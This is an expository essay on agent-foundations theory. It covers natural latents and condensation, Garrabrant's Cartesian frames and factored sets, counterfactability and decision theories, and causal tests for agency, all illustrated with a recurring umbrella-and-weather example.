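Gillen and Chiang report that a condensation is perfect exactly when each latent is a function of each individual observable in its group and the latents satisfy the independences of a DAG with arrows from larger groups to the smaller groups inside them. These conditions are versions of redundancy and mediation, respectively. Eisenstat's main theorem concerns two perfect condensations of the same observables. For any group S, the latents of S and of all groups containing it in either condensation together determine the corresponding latents in the other. Uniqueness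 of natural latents is the special case with one shared latent.

Perfect condensations do not always exist. For example, two fair coins and their XOR have none. Any two of these variables are independent, so any latent that each of two variables determines on its own must be constant. Each variable's own latent must therefore contain a full bit, and a question about all three variables requires three bits, even though their joint entropy is two bits.

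For imperfect condensations, Eisenstat's more general theorem bounds the uncertainty that one set of latents leaves about the other. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) proposes three simpler conditions for a useful bound. There must not be too many latents, any sufficiently large part of a latent's group must nearly determine that latent, and the latents must approximately satisfy the independences above. If the groups also differ enough from one another, the latents of two such condensations should match one to one. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) shows that a low conditioned score implies the second and third conditions, and proves a partial converse.

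Without well-separated groups, the agreement is looser. In Eisenstat's example, an agent divides a random walk into shorter and shorter intervals and uses the position at each cut as a latent. If another agent cuts at different points, the two agents' latents do not match one to one, but a few of one agent's latents approximately determine each latent of the other. Eisenstat would like to find less artificial examples to which the theorems apply.

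Evidence from real data is limited. Kirchner computed the score for features extracted from small language models, including GPT-2. A method that looks for rarely active features scored better than principal components, a standard way to find the main directions of variation, on the openings of children's stories, but principal components did better on a task that required recognising a repeated word. Neither method found useful shared latents in random passages of web text. Kirchner attributes this to using word positions as observables, since the third word of one passage has no particular connection to the third word of another. The experiments did not test the theory's central claim that two good condensations of the same data agree.

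### Would two agents find the same concepts?

In the exact case, the independence pattern identifies the shared concept if it includes all functions of the observables. K is the most detailed variable for which K ⊥ K | X₁ and K ⊥ K | X₂, and it is a natural latent exactly when X₁ ⊥ X₂ | K. The pattern of X₁ and X₂ alone is not enough. A coin and its exact copy have the same pattern as a coin and a noisy copy, but only the first pair has a natural latent.

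In the approximate case, the pattern of independences is no longer enough either. When the first thermometer occasionally shows 3 on a cold day, the kind of day is singled out by its small errors, but a conditional independence statement can only hold or fail, so it doesn't capture the size of an error. Two agents therefore need similar probabilities as well as similar independences.

A more serious limitation is that the agents must already agree on how to divide the world into observables. Suppose a card has a shape, a colour and a number, all chosen independently. If one witness sees the shape and colour and another sees the shape and number, the natural latent is the shape. If the second witness sees the colour and number instead, the natural latent is the colour. The cards and their probabilities are the same in both cases. A factored space with these three features as factors can show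 what any two observations share, but it gives no reason to choose one pair of observations over another.

Wentworth and Lorell state this assumption, and usually picture the observables as separated in space or time. Demski similarly says of condensation that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. These theories explain how new variables can come from old ones, but not where the first ones come from. Emmy could start with what she senses at different places and times. An agent with different senses might start with different variables, and the theorems would then apply only if the two could find some observables in common.

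This still improves on a theory that requires a complete list of variables from the start. The observables can be crude, and the agents don't have to share a factorization, because a natural latent depends only on the joint distribution of the observables. Alice and Bob will find the same natural latents if they make the same predictions about the same two observables, even if Alice uses number and colour as factors and Bob uses number and grueness.

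The theorem assumes that Bob's latent explains all the dependence between the observables. If it leaves half a bit unexplained, the bound on the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent rises by half a bit. Emmy is much smaller than her world, so her latent may leave a great deal unexplained. Even when her latent does determine Alice's, the theorem doesn't limit how long she would take to compute Alice's latent from her own.

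## Separating an agent from its environment

Good concepts help Emmy describe the world but don't identify which events are up to her. In an independence pattern, her action is a variable like any other. To represent her options, a model also needs a way to vary her action while holding the rest of the world fixed.

### Options and environments

Garrabrant's earlier formalism, Cartesian frames, separates an agent from its environment. A Cartesian frame over a set of worlds W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that assigns a world a·e to each option a and environment e. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a frame as a generalised decision matrix. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives an example with an umbrella.

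| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | umbrella in the rain | umbrella in the sun |
| Leave | no umbrella in the rain | no umbrella in the sun |

Let S be a set of worlds, such as those in which Emmy has an umbrella. She can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S, and prevent S if some row lies entirely outside it. She controls S if she can do both. In this frame, Emmy controls whether she has an umbrella but not whether it rains. If we add a third column in which a meteor destroys the Earth before she is born, she controls nothing, because no row guarantees an umbrella. But she can still ensure that she has one if no meteor strikes.

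So "Emmy could bring about S" means that one of her options leads to S in every environment. The definition uses no probabilities, so the row for leaving the umbrella exists even if she is certain to carry it. This avoids the division by zero in the choice between five and ten dollars. The theory does not explain why Emmy has these options, because it assumes free choice from the start.

A frame can also represent what an agent knows. If Emmy sees the weather before choosing, she gains the options of carrying the umbrella only in rain or only in sun. In general, an agent can observe a set of worlds S if, for any two options a and b, the agent has an option that gives the same world as a whenever the result is in S, and the same world as b otherwise.

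An agent cannot observe what she controls. Suppose that in some environment, her option a leads to a result in S and her option b leads to a result outside it. If she could observe S, she would also have an option that copies b when the result is in S and a when it is not. But a result in S would then have to match b's, which is outside S, and a result outside S would have to match a's, which is inside, so no such option can exist. Garrabrant thinks this hints at time, because the facts an agent can observe seem to come before those she controls. It also means that Emmy cannot observe a perfect forecast of her own choice and still be free to act against it.

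Control also depends on the level of description. If the worlds record only whether Emmy gets wet, carrying the umbrella always gives "dry", and leaving it behind can give either outcome. She can ensure that she stays dry but cannot prevent it, because the sun may shine, so she controls nothing in this coarser frame.

The definition leaves open where to draw the boundary between agent and environment, which matters in Newcomb's problem. An agent may take only a closed box, or take it together with a second box that contains $1,000. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expected her to leave the second box. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild use a frame with one column for a full closed box and one for an empty one. This frame includes a world where she takes only the closed box and finds it empty, which an infallible predictor would never allow. Another frame has a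 single column, "the predictor is right", and two worlds: she takes only the closed box and it is full, or she takes both and the closed box is empty. The agent has complete control over the closed box's contents in this second frame but none in the first.

### The split as disjoint histories

Rohin Shah explains that a Cartesian frame can be translated into a factored space by treating A and E as two factors, with a function from their combinations to worlds. The translation loses only the information about which factor is the agent. The history of the agent's choice contains only A, and the history of the environment contains only E, so the two are structurally independent.

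An agent's choice can also involve several factors. Suppose Emmy reads a forecast before she decides about the umbrella, and the model has four independent factors:

1. whether it rains, with probability 0.3
2. whether the forecast is wrong, with probability 0.1
3. whether she carries the umbrella after a forecast of rain, with probability 0.95
4. whether she carries it after a dry forecast, with probability 0.05

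Factors 3 and 4 form her policy, and factors 1 and 2 determine the weather and the forecast. The policy and the environment have disjoint histories and together determine everything in the model, so they define a Cartesian frame with four rows and four columns.

Garrabrant also uses independence to define observation in a factored space. Emmy's response to a rain forecast (factor 3) can take that forecast for granted if two conditions hold:

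- The response is structurally independent of whether the forecast is for rain.
- Given a dry forecast, the response is structurally independent of everything she cares about.

Both conditions hold here. The first fails in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because the agent's response to a full box affects whether the box is full. The second fails in counterfactual mugging, where a coin has landed tails and a stranger asks the agent for money. He explains that if the coin had landed heads, he would have paid anyone he predicted would hand over money on tails. The agent's response to tails therefore affects what happens on heads.

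### When the choice depends on the world

Emmy's action depends on the weather, even though her policy is independent of it. She carries the umbrella on 86% of rainy days and 14% of dry ones, so a neighbour who sees it should raise the probability of rain from 0.30 to about 0.72. No factored space that gives the umbrella and the weather separate factors can fit these numbers.

Treating the policy as Emmy's choice leaves the same problem, because she chose it after years of comparing forecasts with the weather, and her memory of those years is part of the world. In a more detailed model, the policy's history would include factors that determined past weather and perhaps the current climate. The environment's history can also include factors in her policy, if someone predicts the policy and acts on the prediction.

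A coarser description sometimes restores the separation. The argument has three premises:

1. If one variable is a function of another, its history lies inside the other's history.
2. Coarse versions of the choice and the environment may therefore omit factors that the detailed versions share.
3. If they omit every shared factor, their histories are disjoint.

For example, Emmy's full brain state may depend on both the weather and her appetite, while her choice of lunch depends only on her appetite. Her brain state then overlaps with the weather even though her lunch choice doesn't. The argument works only if the coarse choice doesn't depend on the shared factors. It fails for her umbrella choice, which depends on the weather even when described less precisely.

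The umbrella and the weather are structurally independent given the forecast, which she knows, because their histories don't overlap. Given a rain forecast, the umbrella's history is {3}, and given a dry one it is {4}. The weather's history is {1, 2} in both cases, because the forecast ties the weather to the forecasting error. Garrabrant also suggests that an agent might assume an independence to simplify a decision, even if it holds only approximately.

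### Models, choices and consequences

Garrabrant's best-known argument about coarse descriptions concerns order in time, not independence. Like the Go player, Emmy chooses by considering consequences, which therefore seem to come both before and after the choice. MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021) proposes to remove this loop as follows:

1. Emmy's model of the consequences comes before her choice, because she uses it to choose.
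2. Her choice comes before the actual consequences.
3. The model is a coarse version of those consequences.
4. A coarse version of something can come earlier than a detailed version.

The order is then model, choice, consequences. Structural time allows this because a function of a variable never has a larger history than the variable. In a DAG, the arrow runs from the detailed variable to its summary, which places the summary later. One could reverse the arrow, but could then add a second copy of the summary after the detailed variable, and nothing would distinguish the two copies. In a factored space, both copies are the same variable.

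The claim that the model is a coarse version of the consequences is harder to defend, because models can be wrong. Emmy's forecast is not a function of the weather, and its history {1, 2} is not contained in the weather's history {1}. The forecast becomes a function of the consequences if they include a record of it. Suppose a fifth factor determines whether the umbrella works, and let the consequences be a full account of the day. The histories are then {1, 2} for the forecast, {1, 2, 3, 4} for carrying the umbrella and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} for the consequences, which is the order Garrabrant wants. But Emmy's choice falls between the forecast and the consequences because of how she uses the forecast, not just because the forecast is a function of the consequences.

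This order also rules out independence between the model and the choice. If the model can vary and its history lies inside the choice's, the two histories overlap. Removing the loop therefore does not restore the Cartesian split, and Emmy still has to condition on her model or find a coarse choice that does not depend on it.

*Saving Time* applies the same idea to two programs that can read each other's code, where each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Each program's cooperation seems to cause the other's. Garrabrant places an abstract proof of cooperation first and the detailed run of each program after it. A factored space can represent this order only if it includes worlds where the proof does not exist. If the proof exists, those worlds are logically impossible, so the agent needs a way to reason about logical facts it has not yet settled.

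In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant argues that an agent's model of itself has to be coarse. If Emmy examines a prediction of her own reasoning, the prediction is part of that reasoning and cannot contain all of it. She might also respond by doing the opposite of what it predicts. She can work with a partial prediction, or a proof about her choice that leaves out most of the steps.

### Which changes are well defined

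To compare her options, Emmy needs to know what would happen if she carried the umbrella. Like the received bit in the two stations' logs, carrying the umbrella is not a factor. A change in the weather, the forecast error or her own response could bring it about.

In 2022 Garrabrant proposed a test for when such a change is well defined. Let W describe everything the agent cares about, and let C be the event to bring about. C is counterfactable relative to W if, given C, W is structurally independent of every variable whose history lies inside C's history. This means that once C holds, how it came about makes no difference to W. To impose C on a world, we give the factors in C's history the values they have in some world where C holds and leave the other factors unchanged. If C passes the test, every such replacement gives the same value of W.

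In the caretaker example, the event "average output is 3 kilowatts" has both heater settings in its history. In the house without a draught, the event is counterfactable relative to average warming, which depends only on the heaters' average output, but not relative to the warmth of each room, which also depends on how the output is split between the heaters. In the draughty house, the event is not counterfactable even relative to average warming. If W distinguishes every world, the test for counterfactability reduces to Garrabrant's stricter 2021 condition, which requires the event to fix every factor in its history.

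When an event fails the test, Garrabrant recommends making it more specific. "Average output is 3" becomes "the heaters are at 2 and 4", which passes. The more specific event must not depend on any factors outside the original history. He describes two well-known decision theories as different ways to choose it:

- Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by conditioning on it. It fixes every factor in the action's history, choosing each combination with its probability given the action. If Emmy carries the umbrella, the chance of rain is then 0.72.
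- Causal decision theory changes only the factors that belong to the action. It sets factors 3 and 4 to "carry", so the chance of rain stays at 0.30.

Causal and evidential decision theory agree if every option is counterfactable and the agent has not yet made any observations. Garrabrant thinks both choose badly when the options are not counterfactable. Suppose Emmy is deciding whether to cooperate with someone who thinks much as she does. Part of her reasoning also takes place in the other person's head, and part is hers alone. Causal decision theory ignores the shared part, while evidential decision theory changes everything that correlates with her action. Garrabrant expects the right event to depend on the details of her reasoning, but he has no general rule for finding it.

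One objection is that hardly any real event could pass the test. A snowstorm's history includes almost everything that has happened on Earth, and "there was a snowstorm" does not determine all of that. Garrabrant replies that an agent can condition on what it already knows about the past, and that histories are smaller in a high-level model. Under both replies, whether an event passes depends on the description the agent chooses.

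### Finding agents by how they adapt

Causal graphs offer a different test for agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Its graphs pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which describes how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. An experimenter changes one mechanism and checks whether others adapt.

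Suppose carrying an umbrella reduces Emmy's comfort by 1 unit and getting wet reduces it by 4. After a forecast of rain, the chance of rain is about 0.79, so she should carry a sound umbrella. If someone replaces it with one that works on fewer than about 31% of wet days, she should leave it at home. Emmy's choice is a decision because it depends on what carrying the umbrella would achieve. A barometer's needle also responds to the weather, but its position is not a decision, because it would respond the same way whatever we used the reading for.

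The test can also identify goals. If Emmy avoids getting wet only because water damages her papers, she will stop caring whether the umbrella works once we seal the papers. If she still cares after we have removed every effect of getting wet, she wants to stay dry for its own sake.

In a factored space, no single distribution shows this kind of adaptation, because its independence pattern describes only how variables relate while their mechanisms stay fixed. Whether the umbrella works is independent of Emmy's policy on each day, but if the umbrella becomes less reliable, the probabilities of factors 3 and 4 change as well.

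The method needs a list of variables and a way to change their mechanisms separately. Its result also depends on what the model includes. For example, a simple thermostat will keep following its rule if we connect it to a cooler instead of a heater. But a model that includes the engineer, who would notice the change and rewrite the rule, may classify the thermostat's setting as a decision.

### What competent behaviour reveals

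A simpler version of the umbrella problem shows how Richens and Everitt's theorem recovers a causal model from an agent's choices. Emmy now chooses without a forecast, and an operator keeps the day dry with a probability q that she knows. Otherwise, it rains with a probability p that we don't know. With losses of 1 for carrying the umbrella and 4 for getting wet, she should carry it if (1 − q)p is greater than 1/4. If she stops carrying it once q passes 1/2, we can infer that p = 1/2.

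If someone has seeded the clouds and Emmy does not stop until q = 2/3, the chance of rain after seeding must be 3/4, so her choices show that seeding makes rain more likely. The theorem shows that repeating this for many combinations of changes recovers the causal graph and probabilities of the variables that affect her score, apart from exceptional cases. The result still holds approximately if she makes small mistakes. For example, if her choices never score more than 0.1 units below the best option, a switch at q = 1/2 implies that p is between 0.45 and 0.55.

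Garrabrant and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason for any theory of intelligence to include causality. But the theorem does not explain where an agent ends and its environment begins, because it assumes that the decision is already separate from the relevant parts of the environment.

The theorem also takes the variables as given. In the earlier example of an object with a number and a colour, changing the number while keeping the colour also changes whether the object is grue. If we keep its grueness instead, its colour changes. An agent that handles one set of interventions well may handle the other badly, and the theorem recovers a causal model only in terms of the interventions used to test the agent.

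In 2025 Richens, Everitt and two co-authors extended the approach to agents whose actions change the environment. They showed that if an agent reliably achieves a wide range of multi-step goals, its policy is enough to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The estimates improve as the agent handles longer goals and fails less often. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain this information. The extension still assumes that the agent observes the full state and that the states and actions are given, which Emmy cannot assume.

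### Is the boundary already in the factors?

One possible objection is that a factorization merely repeats a boundary someone has already drawn. The four worlds of the umbrella example also factor into whether Emmy has an umbrella and whether this matches the weather (an umbrella in rain or none in sun). With these factors, changing whether she has an umbrella while keeping the match fixed changes the weather, so the choice of factors determines what she can affect. In the comments on *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant agrees that even a simple computer simulation has an enormous number of factorizations, each with its own order in time.

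Probabilities can rule out some of these factorizations, as they did for number and grueness. Suppose Emmy ignores the forecast and carries an umbrella on 60% of days, independently of the weather. With a 30% chance of rain, umbrella and match are dependent, so they cannot be the factors. If the chance of rain were exactly 50%, both factorizations would fit. The data can therefore support a boundary only if the two sides are independent. Emmy's usual choices are not independent of the weather, because she follows the forecast.

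Even then, independence does not show which side is the agent. Transposing the matrix gives an equally valid frame in which the weather is the agent, with rain and sun as its options, and Emmy is its environment. Independence also does not distinguish a choice from a coin toss. Garrabrant accepts this in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, saying that the theory concerns what agents could do and that one can add utilities and predictions of behaviour later.

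Garrabrant takes a similar view of subagents in the interview with Filan. A department is a subagent of a company if, given the company's output, the department's choices carry no further information about the parts of the world we care about. Filan points out that this definition still holds if we swap the department with the world. Garrabrant prefers not to decide in advance which variables count as agents, and says factored sets have left him more confused about how to define an agent. He hopes agents might turn out to be places where different time orderings conflict. For example, Emmy's plan to eat may explain her trip to the shop, although she eats after the trip.

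Nobody appears to have built a full decision theory on these ideas. Shah noted in 2021 that factored sets had not yet been applied to embedded agency, the problem that motivated them. Counterfactability makes the problem more precise by separating which event an option refers to from what would follow from that event. Once Emmy has an event that passes the test and probabilities for the remaining factors, she can calculate the event's expected value. She still has to work out which parts of the world her reasoning determines, including any copies of that reasoning outside her head.
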